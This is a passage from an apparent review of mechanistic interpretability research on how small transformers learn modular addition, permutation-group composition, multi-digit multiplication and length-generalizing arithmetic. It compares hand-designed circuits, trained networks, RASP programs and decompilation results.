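It is less clear that trained ReLU networks use cosines. He et al. report that fitted cosines match the learned weights almost perfectly, but *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that square waves, which jump between two values, better describe the input weights of its ReLU networks. The paper also compares hand-built networks of both kinds at several widths, with 40 random seeds. Square-wave inputs were more accurate with ReLU, and cosines were more accurate with squaring. The two studies used different architectures, which may explain the disagreement. If ReLU networks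 do learn square waves, then Gromov's design was right for squared units but only an approximation for ReLU, and researchers improved it by copying the trained network.

### Permutations: matrices or cosets

The numbers modulo p form a group under addition, which is a set whose members combine in pairs in a way that can be undone. The ways of rearranging five objects form another group, S5, which has 120 members. The order of combining matters in S5, so rearranging by a and then by b usually gives a different result from b and then a. Researchers trained the same kind of small network on both groups but disagreed about what it had learned on S5.

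*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes that networks use group representations, which generalise the circle. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, the matrix for a is a rotation by wa. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each c by a trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) that is largest when c is correct. For rotations, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's score.

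Chughtai and colleagues' evidence on S5 looked strong. The tables of input vectors used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, the number that two particular representations need. The traces for those two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Removing the part of the hidden layer that corresponds to the larger product matrix raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Networks with different random starts used different representations, so Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks universally learn circuits from the same family, but vary in which ones they learn.

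Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case with numbers in place of matrices. They found neurons that take only a few distinct values. Applying permutation a and then permutation b moves the object in place x to place y only if a moves it to the place from which b fills y. If the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, a neuron can take the value of the place to which a moves the object and subtract the value of the place from which b fills y. The result is zero exactly when the two places match. The answers for all 25 choices of x and y identify the combined permutation.

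The set of permutations that move x to y is a coset, a shifted copy of a smaller group inside S5, so Stander and colleagues call these coset circuits. In their S5 and S6 networks, more than 99.2% of neurons showed some concentration on cosets. As predicted, reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 0%, while reversing both had no effect, because the circuits depend only on whether the two contributions sum to zero. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which is also consistent with coset circuits, since ReLU discards half of the non-zero results.

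Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that both groups of researchers had described single neurons correctly but neither had explained how the neurons work together. In the main representation of S5, each permutation's matrix shuffles five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Measuring those five vectors along one direction gives five values, like the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 above. A neuron with values of this form is built from matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues proved that any neuron with both properties must have this form.

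The full circuit has one neuron for each pair of vectors, 25 in all, and every neuron must measure along the same direction. When these conditions hold, the combined score depends only on how c differs from the correct answer. The number of neurons needed also explains why networks in the earlier results learned one representation of S5 much more often than another of the same dimension. The rarer one shuffles at least ten vectors, so it needs at least 100 neurons.

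Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by turning each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. If an account is a good explanation, its program should need far less computation than trying every input. On 100 networks trained on S5, their program took about a third as long as a full check. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and almost none for about half. Many of the networks on which it failed broke one of the conditions, for instance by measuring along different directions. The program based on cosets alone never guaranteed any accuracy, though Wu and colleagues concede that a different translation of the coset account might have done better.

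They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm, and the effects were in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was only weak evidence for it, because rival explanations predict the same effects. The dispute is now settled for roughly half of these networks.

### One abstract algorithm behind the variants

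The group of integers modulo a prime contains no smaller groups except the trivial one, so its cosets seem useless for addition. McCracken and colleagues instead use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie near one another on a circle. They base this approach on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each circle gives similar but less precise information. In the example modulo 7, the numbers close to the answer are 1, 2 and 3 at frequency 1, and 5, 2 and 6 at frequency 2, so only 2 is in both sets.

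The abstract algorithm picks a few random frequencies, uses neurons to mark the approximate coset that contains the answer at each one, and adds up the results. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, with four random frequencies and a modulus of 113, the right answer has at least a 50% chance of outscoring every other answer by more than 0.4, out of a maximum score of 4. Nanda and colleagues' networks used three to five frequencies.

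The experiments cover Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain networks without attention, with one to four layers. In all three, the number of frequencies grew logarithmically with the modulus. In networks without attention, McCracken and colleagues could replace the neurons in every layer with fitted sine waves and keep 100% accuracy. In transformers, the replacements after the first layer also had to include products of sine waves. Networks trained on addition modulo 66, which has exact cosets, tended to learn the frequencies that match those cosets.

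This is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' distinction between the Clock and the Pizza, because the two differ in how they combine a and b, which the abstract algorithm leaves open. In terms of the five levels of match, Clock and Pizza networks give the same outputs and encode the input numbers in the same form, but they differ in their attention and intermediate computations. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a similar reconciliation. It treats the two input circles as a torus, the surface of a ring, and argues that every network approximates the same map from that torus to the circle of answers through different intermediate forms. The abstract algorithm rules out a memorised table and the subtraction rule, but sharing it is a looser likeness than the one Cho and colleagues claimed between the heads of their designed and trained adders.

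Two papers from 2026 extend the pattern to other settings. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* finds one frequency per neuron modulo 15, where each frequency is a pair of numbers, one for the factor 3 and one for the factor 5. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* trained an image generator to draw the sum of two pictured numbers. The generator's attention layer carries waves in a and waves in b, and the products of these waves first appear in the feed-forward layer, so it multiplies outside attention, as a Pizza network does. Waves also appear in large language models, which were not trained specifically on modular sums.

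*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) comes closest to predicting a network's solution before training instead of finding it afterwards. It follows Stander and colleagues' set-up on S5, training on 40% of the multiplication table, and computes in advance the subspace in which the learned solution will lie. The calculation uses only the table and the way the group rearranges its own members. Unlike the explicit solutions of 2023, the prediction can't have been fitted to the trained weights. But it identifies only the space in which the network represents the group, and a network could use that space in more than one way, as the Clock and the Pizza do with the same circles.

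## Multiplication: designed procedures and what trained models do

Modular addition has no columns and no carries. Long multiplication has both, and every digit of one number also has to meet every digit of the other. With the digits numbered from the right as before, column k of the answer collects all the products a_i b_j whose positions add up to k. Write p_k for their sum, c_k for the carry coming in and s_k for the answer digit. Then

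p_k = sum of a_i b_j over all i + j = k

s_k = (p_k + c_k) mod 10

c_(k+1) = (p_k + c_k) / 10, rounded down

with c_0 = 0. For 8331 × 5015:

| Column | Digit products | Sum | Carry in | Total | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1×1 + 3×5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 3 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 4 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
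| 5 | 3×5 + 8×0 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The answer is 41,779,965. Column 3 alone uses all eight operand digits, and because of the carries, its answer digit depends on ten of the sixteen digit products. The next digit to the left depends on thirteen. The carries are also much larger than in addition, and can reach 35 with four-digit numbers. The first and last digits of the answer are easier, because the units digit needs only one product and a network can often predict the highest digit from the leading digits of the operands.

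Reversing the answer helps less in multiplication than in addition. In addition, a written digit reveals whether its column produced a carry, but in multiplication it reveals only the last digit of the carry into its column. In column 4, the written 7 and the product sum 23 show that the incoming carry ended in 4, but it could have been 4, 14, 24 or 34. The network has to get the rest of the carry from the lower columns.

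### Designs by column and by row

A designer can work column by column, as in the table, or multiply the whole first number by each digit of the second and add up the rows, as schools teach.

Cho and colleagues chose to work column by column when they extended their hand-built adder to multiply a number of any length by a two-digit number. Their example is 7595 × 79 = 600005, whose column sums are 45, 116, 108, 98 and 49, starting from the units. Suppose the network has written the lowest four digits, 5, 0, 0 and 0. For the next digit, it adds the ones digit of 49, the tens digit of 98 and the hundreds digit of 108, which gives 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. To find the carry, it makes the same calculation for the column below, which gives 8 + 0 + 1 = 9, and subtracts the 0 it has just written, leaving 9. A difference between 8 and 10 means a carry of 1, so the total is 19 + 1 = 20 and the network writes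 0.

The construction has two layers and ten heads. In the first layer, one head marks the units digit of the second operand and another marks its tens digit. A third marks everything from the multiplication sign onwards, so later heads search for digits only in the first operand. In the second layer, seven heads copy one digit each. Two copy the 7 and the 9 of 79, and the other five copy neighbouring digits of the first operand. Feed-forward layers then do all the multiplying and carrying. The maximum length the design can handle doubles with every six numbers added to the vector at each position. When Cho and colleagues trained networks on this task, networks with one layer failed even on the training examples, and two layers were enough.

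This design needs a separate head for each digit it fetches, so a version for two long numbers would need many heads. In their second paper, Cho and colleagues avoid this by having the network write out the rows. For 37 × 925, it first writes the products of 37 with 5, 2 and 9, which are 185, 074 and 333. It then adds these rows one at a time, shifting each one place further left than the last, and writes the running totals 00185, 00925 and 34225. All these numbers appear with their digits reversed, and each token gets three position numbers, which link it to a digit of the first operand, a digit of the second and a column of the total.

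Cho and colleagues trained models on operands of up to ten digits. With the scratchpad and the coupled positions, the median model still got at least 78.55% of products right when one operand had up to 20 digits and the other up to 15. Without the scratchpad, no model could handle even the full range of lengths it had trained on. The scratchpad specifies the text the network writes but not its weights, so many different circuits could produce the same text.

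Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had AI agents write the weights of transformers in code, without training. One of these transformers, written by Claude Opus 5.5, multiplies two five-digit numbers using three attention heads in two layers and no MLP. In the first layer, the head at each digit of the second number multiplies the whole first number by that digit. For 12345 × 67890, the head at the 6 gives each digit of 12345 a score equal to the logarithm of (6 × the digit's place value). Softmax exponentiates the scores, which cancels the logarithm, so the weighted digits add up to a number proportional to 6 × 12345 = 74,070.

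Softmax normally rescales the weights to sum to 1, which would cancel the 6. The agent prevents this by giving the multiplication sign a very large score and a value of zero. That score accounts for nearly all of the sum that softmax divides by, so every row is divided by almost the same constant.

In the second layer, one head adds the five rows with the right place values and gets 838,102,050. The other head subtracts the digits already written, and the network picks the next digit as in long division, working from the highest digit down. Like Litzenberger's adder, the multiplier has no columns or carries and needs double precision. A 190-word description of the procedure was enough for a fresh session of the same AI to rebuild a perfect multiplier.

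### Training with a disappearing scratchpad

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares a network that learned to multiply four-digit numbers with one that did not. Both had two layers with four attention heads each and were trained from scratch on the same 80,800 products, with the digits of every number in reverse order. The unsuccessful network's training examples contained only the operands and the answer. It got about 81% of individual digits right but no more than about 1% of whole products, and a network with twelve layers of eight heads did no better.

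The successful network was trained with implicit chain of thought. At first, each example included the working between the question and the answer. For 8331 × 5015, the working was the partial products 41655, 83310, 0 and 41655000, along with running totals. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until none was left. The network then had to do the work internally, and it got all 1,000 test products right.

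In the unsuccessful network, the errors disappeared first on columns 0, 1 and 7, then on column 2. The errors on columns 3 to 6 never fell enough. Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training leads to a solution that lacks the links between distant digits.

They first tested this by changing one operand digit at random and measuring how much the scores for each answer digit changed. In the successful network, the middle answer digits responded to all the operand digits they should depend on. In the other network, many of those responses were missing. This shows where the other network fails, but little about how the successful one multiplies, because any network that multiplies correctly must respond to the right digits.

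The second test is more informative. Bai and colleagues looked for the column total, p_k + c_k, in the second layer's residual stream, between the attention heads and the MLP. They used a linear probe, a vector fitted so that its dot product with the residual stream predicts the total. The probe's errors were much smaller in the successful network. A network could produce the right digit without holding the total in this form, so the successful network does resemble the column procedure in this respect. However, the researchers did no patching, so the result does not prove that the network uses the total.

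### Storing products and fetching them later

The attention maps suggest how the network computes the total. Once both operands are in the context, each first-layer head attends mostly to one digit of each operand. Bai and colleagues propose that the network stores the product of those two digits at the current position. To produce an answer digit, second-layer heads read the positions where the relevant products are stored. The researchers call this pattern an attention tree.

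Column 2 of 8331 × 5015 depends on 3×5, 3×1, 1×0 and the carry. On average over 1,000 test products, the first-layer heads at the position of b_0 read a_2 and b_0, which here are 3 and 5. At the position of b_2, one head reads a_1 and b_1 and another reads a_0 and b_2. Second-layer heads then read both positions, along with the position of the first answer digit, where the network has stored a_1 b_0 and a_0 b_1 for the carry.

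Bai and colleagues could not trace a_0 b_0 with certainty, though it has little effect on this column. They also had some freedom in finding such trees, because by the time the network writes column 2, about a dozen earlier positions could hold stored products, each with four first-layer heads, and there are only sixteen products to find. Counting the irrelevant products that the second-layer heads also read would show how selective the tree is. They did not ablate heads, so this part of their account depends on attention maps.

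The written steps they taught were arranged in rows, while the circuit they describe is arranged in columns. If they are right, the network did not simply learn to do those steps without writing them out. However, they probed for column totals and not for the rows, so the network might hold the rows too.

### The shape of digits and products

An attention head that puts weight α on digit a_i and the rest on b_j outputs approximately αA_i + (1 − α)B_j, where A_i and B_j are the vectors it passes on for the two digits. Over all pairs of digits, these outputs form a Minkowski sum, the set of points made by adding each member of one set to each member of another. In a three-dimensional plot, the outputs form ten clusters, one for each value of the first digit. Each cluster is a smaller copy of the overall shape, with one point for each value of the second digit.

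Bai and colleagues describe this as how heads implement partial products, but the head adds the two digits' vectors rather than multiplying them. Both digits stay recoverable, and a later component has to compute their product. That component is probably the first layer's MLP, although they did not test this.

If the network stored digits as evenly spaced points on a line and averaged them equally, 2 and 6 would have the same average as 4 and 4, though their products are 12 and 16. Storing digits in more dimensions can give such pairs different averages.

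The successful network does use more dimensions. Just before the output, the even digits form one regular pentagon and the odd digits another, with digits five apart at matching corners. The two pentagons make a prism, which corresponds to waves of frequency 2 and 5 over the ten digits. In the unsuccessful network, the digits form no obvious shape. A fit with six waves, one of them constant, explains a median of 99% of the variation in the final vectors, 95% in the last MLP's output weights and 84% in the table of digit vectors. The 84% is less impressive than it looks, because six waves would explain about 56% of the variation in ten random numbers. The paper also reports a perfect fit with all the frequencies, which is guaranteed because ten waves can reproduce any ten numbers.

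### Other ways to make training work

To test their diagnosis, Bai and colleagues trained the same small network without any written working but with an extra penalty. They attached a linear readout to two second-layer heads and penalised it for missing the column total:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (mean squared error of the column totals)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network reached 99% accuracy. It learned the ends of the answer first and worked inwards, finishing with column 5. The result supports the idea that ordinary training fails to find the column total. It is weaker evidence about what networks learn by themselves, since the researchers told this one which intermediate value to compute.

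The network with the penalty also formed attention trees, but one of its second-layer heads attended to all the needed operand digits at once. The two successful networks therefore seem to gather digits somewhat differently, even though they have the same architecture and compute the same total.

Transformers can learn to multiply without written working or a special penalty. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, reached 99.9% accuracy on five-digit products with a deeper network, reversed answers and a larger share of easy examples, whose second operand had at most one nonzero digit. With depth and reversal but without the easy examples, accuracy was 8.7%. This fits the failure of Bai and colleagues' twelve-layer network, which also had depth and reversed numbers but no such examples. Bai and colleagues also cite a two-billion-parameter model that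 reached 95% through ordinary fine-tuning. Their result is therefore better read as a failure of one training recipe than as a limit of transformers.

Qiu and colleagues also show directly that overlapping products cause the difficulty. They trained one-layer networks on multipliers such as 30004, whose two non-zero digits produce rows that overlap in only two columns. With reversed answers, accuracy was 34% and 43% in those two columns and at least 96% in each of the others. With five free digits in the multiplier, accuracy in most of the middle columns fell to about 10%, the same as guessing.

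### The learned circuit beside the designs

| Part | Cho and colleagues' design, any length × 2 digits | Mehta and colleagues' multiplier, 5 × 5 digits | Bai and colleagues' trained network, 4 × 4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit written | Units | Highest | Units |
| Organisation | Columns | Rows, then the whole product | Apparently columns |
| First-layer heads | Mark where digits are | Multiply a whole number by one digit | Read one digit from each operand |
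| Second-layer heads | Copy one digit each | Add rows and subtract written digits | Fetch stored products |
| Where digits multiply | Feed-forward layers, just before output | Attention weights | Probably the first MLP, at earlier positions |
| Carry | From the written digit and nearby columns | None | Included in the column total; source unclear |
| Form of a digit | Plain value | Plain value | Waves |

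The trained network is closer to Cho and colleagues' design than to Mehta and colleagues' multiplier, because both work by column and both seem to multiply in their MLPs. But the design fetches all its digits at the last moment, while the trained network does much of the work in advance and stores the results at earlier positions. A design with one head for each digit would need at least eight second-layer heads for column 3, and this network has only four. Storing products early gets around that limit. A person could have thought of this, since programmers often store intermediate results, but none of the three designs does it in quite this way.

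In terms of the five levels of match, the trained network and the column design share some subtasks (digit products and column totals) but differ in their attention patterns and number representations. The network's success depended on its training method, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training favours this circuit.

### Subtasks chosen in advance

Qiu and colleagues listed subtasks modelled on how people multiply, then looked for them in a trained network. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* extends this work. It shares some researchers and results with the earlier paper, so the two are not independent evidence. The later paper reports 99.9% on full products with depth and reversal alone, but that combination reached only 8.7% in the earlier one, so the later networks were probably trained on the easy examples too.

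The detailed analysis covers a simpler task, multiplying a five-digit number by a single digit. The main subtasks are "base multiply", the product of two digits; "carry", which finds the carry from the previous column; and "use carry and further carry", as in addition. In a one-layer network with three heads and reversed answers, the researchers mean-ablated each head and measured the loss on examples of each subtask:

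| Head removed | Base multiply | Carry | Use carry and further carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Head 0 | 0.315 | 7.846 | 0.784 |
| Head 1 | 0.632 | 0.979 | 6.161 |
| Head 2 | 5.552 | 1.258 | 1.116 |

Each subtask seems to have its own head. The paper calls the smaller effects minor, but a loss of 1.258 means the network typically gives the right digit a probability of about 28%, down from nearly 100%. The heads' jobs overlap much more than in Quirke and Barez's one-layer adder, where removing an irrelevant head barely raised the loss.

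The pattern is also odd if the subtasks are what their names suggest. A column that uses a carry and passes one on still needs its own digit product, so removing the base-multiply head should greatly raise the loss on those examples too, yet it rises only to 1.116. Either head 2 does something narrower than multiplying digits, or the researchers measured the loss in a way that isolates the carry. It is also not very surprising that the three largest effects fall on three different heads, since this would happen two times in nine if each subtask's largest effect fell on a head at random. The size of the gaps is better evidence than this one-to-one match.

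The part of the account about carries makes arithmetical sense. A network that writes the units first can recover each carry from three visible digits, as in addition. With a one-digit multiplier u, the carry into any column is at most 8, so subtracting the answer digit s_i from a_i u and rounding up to a multiple of ten gives ten times the outgoing carry. In 47134 × 9 = 424206, the tens column gives 3×9 − 0 = 27, which rounds up to 30, so the carry is 3. In the network that writes answers in reverse, one head does attend mainly to the answer digits already written, and accuracy with three heads is 99.8%. With answers in the usual order, accuracy was at most 91.2% for every number of heads the researchers tried.

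Choosing the subtasks in advance seems to make it easier to find a human-like interpretation. The researchers sorted examples by subtask and found that errors on base multiplication fell first and errors on passing carries along fell last. But these categories describe the problems, not parts of the network, and examples that depend on more digits would probably be harder to learn by any method. As with addition, the clear split of subtasks among heads depends on how many heads the researchers chose. With fewer than three, one head did several jobs, and with more than three, several heads did the same job. Networks trained from other random starts, and on numbers of 10 and 15 digits, had similar attention patterns, which suggests that the split is at least repeatable.

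Bai and colleagues also decided in advance what to look for, but they ran the same probe on a network that had failed to learn, and the probe did worse there. A stricter control would be a network that succeeds by a different method, such as Mehta and colleagues' multiplier, which never multiplies just two digits or computes a carry. Sorting its test problems by subtask would still give the same neat categories. Ablation would show that it doesn't work by those subtasks, because removing any one of its three heads would cause errors in every category.

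## Testing what a design predicts: longer numbers, network size and extracted programs

Researchers can check some predictions of a design without looking inside a network. The column method applies the same rule in every column, so a network that learned it from short numbers should also add long ones, while a network that memorized answers or fixed positions should not. If a procedure needs a certain number of layers and heads, a network with fewer should fail to learn it.

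### From 30 digits to 200

Cho and colleagues trained one-layer, four-head transformers with coupled positions to add numbers. They counted a number length as solved if the median run got more than 95% of sums entirely right.

| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers solved |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 200 digits |
| 40 digits | 200 digits |

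These networks had position numbers for only 200 digits. With more position numbers and training on up to 160 digits, the limit rose to 500 digits.

Other ways of marking position did much worse after training on up to 30 digits. Index hinting puts a letter before each digit to name its column, so 653 + 49 becomes a0b6c5d3 + a0b0c4d9. Networks trained with these hints reached about 50 digits and failed completely at 70 and above. Networks did even worse with no position encoding, or with ordinary position numbers that started at a random point.

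Getting 95% of 200-digit sums right requires about 99.97% accuracy on each digit, so the result is impressive. But Cho and colleagues used 200-digit sums to choose which version of each network to keep from its training run. The results therefore show that a network trained on short sums has weights that work on long ones at some point in training, but it may lose them as training continues.

The trained networks also handle far fewer digits than the design. With 512 numbers per token, the hand-built adder can handle up to 2^247 − 2 digits, whereas the network trained on 10 digits stopped at 70. A likely cause is that attention heads give each irrelevant token a tiny weight, and those weights add up as the input grows. A 200-digit sum already has about 600 tokens. A designer can avoid this problem by making attention as sharp as necessary.

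Networks with one to five layers performed about equally well, but six-layer networks did slightly worse. Cho and colleagues suggest that deeper networks learn shortcuts that work only at the training lengths, though they didn't look for such shortcuts inside the networks. Their best six-layer runs were nearly perfect up to 200 digits, so six layers can implement a general method, and depth seems to affect how often training produces one.

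Chance strongly affects how well a network adds numbers longer than those it was trained on. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer networks to add numbers of up to 40 digits, with reversed answers and index hints. Ten runs that differed only in their random starting weights were all perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. The best run got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. Perfect accuracy at the training lengths is therefore weak evidence of which procedure a network has learned.

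Without index hints, networks trained on up to 10 digits often got 11-digit sums wrong because they added a digit next to the one they should have added. Networks with hints made errors about as often with carries as without. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding the right digits, which position coupling makes easy.

### What long random sums leave open

Success at 200 digits rules out any method that holds the whole sum in one number, as Litzenberger's hand-set adder does, but not a network that uses only a few columns to work out each carry. If it used the four columns below, it would get only about 1% of random 200-digit sums wrong and so pass the 95% threshold.

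*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry chain, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. The networks used index hints and had trained on random sums, in which long chains almost never occur. With reversed answers, most of the 20 runs were perfect once the training numbers were longer than 40 digits. With answers in the usual order, the networks failed, although networks did well with both formats on random 50-digit sums.

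The networks with reversed answers therefore cannot have relied on a short window of columns. They probably recovered each carry from the digit they had just written, as the hand-built adder does. The networks that wrote answers in the usual order may well have used a short window, which would explain why they succeeded on random sums and failed on long chains. When Zhou and colleagues changed the training data so that long and short chains were equally common, networks of this kind learned to handle the long ones too.

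### Does the network need to be as big as the design?

Cho and colleagues designed a one-layer network with four heads to add many numbers using running totals. They then trained networks of twelve sizes on sums of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. The smallest, with one layer and two heads, did worst. It could handle sums of more numbers than those in training, but failed as soon as the numbers themselves were longer. The network with one layer and four heads worked well, which is consistent with the design.

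A network with two layers of two heads each did even better, getting at least 90% of sums right for every combination up to thirty numbers of thirty digits. The design's four heads could also be spread over these two layers, because they read only the input vectors, which stay available in the residual stream. In the largest network, with six layers of eight heads each, accuracy fell to 67.8% at worst.

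The design proves only that four heads are enough for the task. It doesn't show that the task needs four, or that the trained networks use them as the design does. A trained network can need fewer heads than a design has. Cho and colleagues' design for adding two numbers has two heads, but MicroAdder, the 57-parameter trained adder, adds ten-digit numbers with one. Accuracy also showed no overall trend with size across the twelve networks, which Cho and colleagues attribute to chance in training. Chance could also explain at least part of the two-head failure.

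The evidence from multiplication by a two-digit number looks stronger, because one-layer networks failed outright. Cho and colleagues cite this failure as their reason for believing that two layers is the minimum. Networks with two or more layers, trained on first operands of up to 40 digits, could handle 100 digits or more.

This can be proved for their format. The units digits of the two operands share a position number, so a one-layer network receives exactly the same set of vectors for 7595 × 79 as for 7599 × 75, where the units digits are swapped, and must give the same answer to both. The correct products are 600,005 and 569,925, which already differ in the tens digit. Addition doesn't have this problem because swapping two digits within a column leaves the sum unchanged.

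The proof makes the two-layer result less useful as evidence for the design, because it applies to every one-layer network in this format, so any procedure that multiplies correctly needs the second layer. Cho and colleagues' ten-head design uses its first layer to mark the digits of the second operand, and other procedures must also tell the operands apart.

A different design can also predict a very different network size. *ALTA* (2024) describes a program that adds two numbers in a transformer with two more layers than the longer number has digits, so it would need 202 layers for 200-digit addition. Cho and colleagues' trained networks add numbers of that length with one layer, helped by an output format that lets them use the digits they have already written.

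### Short programs as predictors

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had reason to expect reversed answers to generalize better, based on programs they had written for both formats. The programs were in a version of RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. A RASP instruction either changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does, or selects earlier positions that meet a condition and combines their values, as an attention head does. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

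RASP can express some procedures that a transformer could carry out but would probably not learn. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version, RASP-L, which allows only small whole numbers. Its programs can compare two positions or move to the next one, but cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving the input's length to find its middle.

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if two conditions hold:

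- A short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.
- The training examples are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

They found short programs for counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying a list without repeats, but none for plain addition, parity, or copying a list with repeats. Networks trained on the first four tasks generalized well. On addition and parity, networks did no better than chance once the input was five or more tokens longer than in training.

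Plain addition is awkward in RASP-L because a program must do arithmetic on positions to match up the digits, and because the carries move in the opposite direction to the output. Index hints solve the first problem by letting the program search for a matching letter, and reversing the answer solves the second. The program then recovers each carry from the previous column's two input digits and the answer digit already written for that column, the same three digits that Cho and colleagues' carry head reads.

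The program for the usual order is much longer. For each column that produces a carry, it has to find the nearest column to the left whose digits do not sum to 9, because the carry stops there. In 0555 + 0448, the carry from the units passes through the tens and hundreds and stops at the thousands, where both digits are 0. This procedure, like carry states or a weighted sum, could explain how the accurate left-to-right adders in the 46-model study find their carries.

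Zhou and colleagues tested the conjecture by using it to choose formats that should generalize better, and those formats did. However, they describe the conjecture as "primarily phenomenological, as opposed to mechanistic", and do not claim that a trained network's weights resemble the program. They also don't say exactly how short a program must be, and failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists.

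Zhou and colleagues did test whether networks follow the program for counting, which gives the next number until it reaches the end of the range. When they fed trained networks random numbers in place of a proper count, the networks still nearly always answered with the last number plus one. The networks' main error was stopping too early. Zhou and colleagues did this kind of test only for counting. The corresponding test for addition would supply a wrong answer digit, as in the test that could settle how MicroAdder gets its carries.

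Later theory made the conjecture more precise. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that, under certain idealized assumptions about training, transformers generalize to longer inputs on any task that can be programmed in a related language, C-RASP. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) says this framework explains why addition is difficult. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the framework the most predictive account known.

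But the guarantee can have little practical use. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, for C-RASP programs in general, the training lengths needed can grow faster than any computable function. A network trained on 40 digits may therefore fail at 100 because 40 digits were too few, so its failure does not show that the task lacks a suitable program.

### Turning a trained network into a program

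Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tested directly whether networks that generalize contain short programs. Their method, decompilation, has three stages.

They begin by rewriting the network as a program in their own version of RASP. In the first layer, each position holds the sum of a token vector and a position vector. An attention score multiplies two such sums, so it splits into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each part becomes a line of the program. Later layers also read the outputs of earlier ones, so the number of lines grows quickly. A one-layer network with four heads becomes 56 lines, and a four-layer network with four heads per layer becomes 16,201,616. The rewriting is exact only if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalization,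 the network's rescaling of the residual stream.

Next, they prune the program with causal tests, replacing connections with learned constants and removing the connections whose replacement makes little difference to the output. Finally, they try to replace the remaining tables of weights with simple named operations, such as "select the matching token". They accept a program if, on at least 90% of inputs, it gives the same output as the network at every position that counts.

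For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program both shrank to the same three lines, which count how often each symbol occurs and choose the most common.

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They used 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. For each task, they took the network that generalized best:

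| | Generalized to longer inputs | Generalized and decompiled | Did not generalize | Did not generalize but decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Some of the extracted programs match ones that Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2023. Their sorting program is a single line that outputs the smallest number in the list that is larger than the last one written. The extracted program has an attention head that favours that number, followed by a step that picks it out. To copy a list with no repeated tokens, the extracted program finds the current token earlier in the input and outputs the token that followed it, as Zhou and colleagues had proposed. These two cases are better evidence of a match than the algorithms that researchers worked out from trained adders, because people wrote the programs before anyone extracted them from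 a network.

Failure to decompile a network is harder to interpret. Layer normalization was the obstacle for all five languages on which networks generalized but the method failed. Those networks could still contain simple procedures that the method cannot express.

Decompiling is also less closely linked to length generalization than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different random starts on each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. On one task, two networks decompiled although neither generalized. On another, all ten generalized but only seven decompiled. Three networks that were nearly perfect at the training lengths but failed on longer inputs decompiled when the program had to match them only at the training lengths.

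Huang and colleagues tested addition using binary numbers, and it was one of the three failures. Their best network, which they could not decompile, got 50.0% of sums right on inputs of up to 50 tokens, 1.1% at 51 to 100 tokens and 0.0% at 101 to 150. The other two failures were parity and copying with repeats. These are the same three tasks for which Zhou and colleagues had found no short program.

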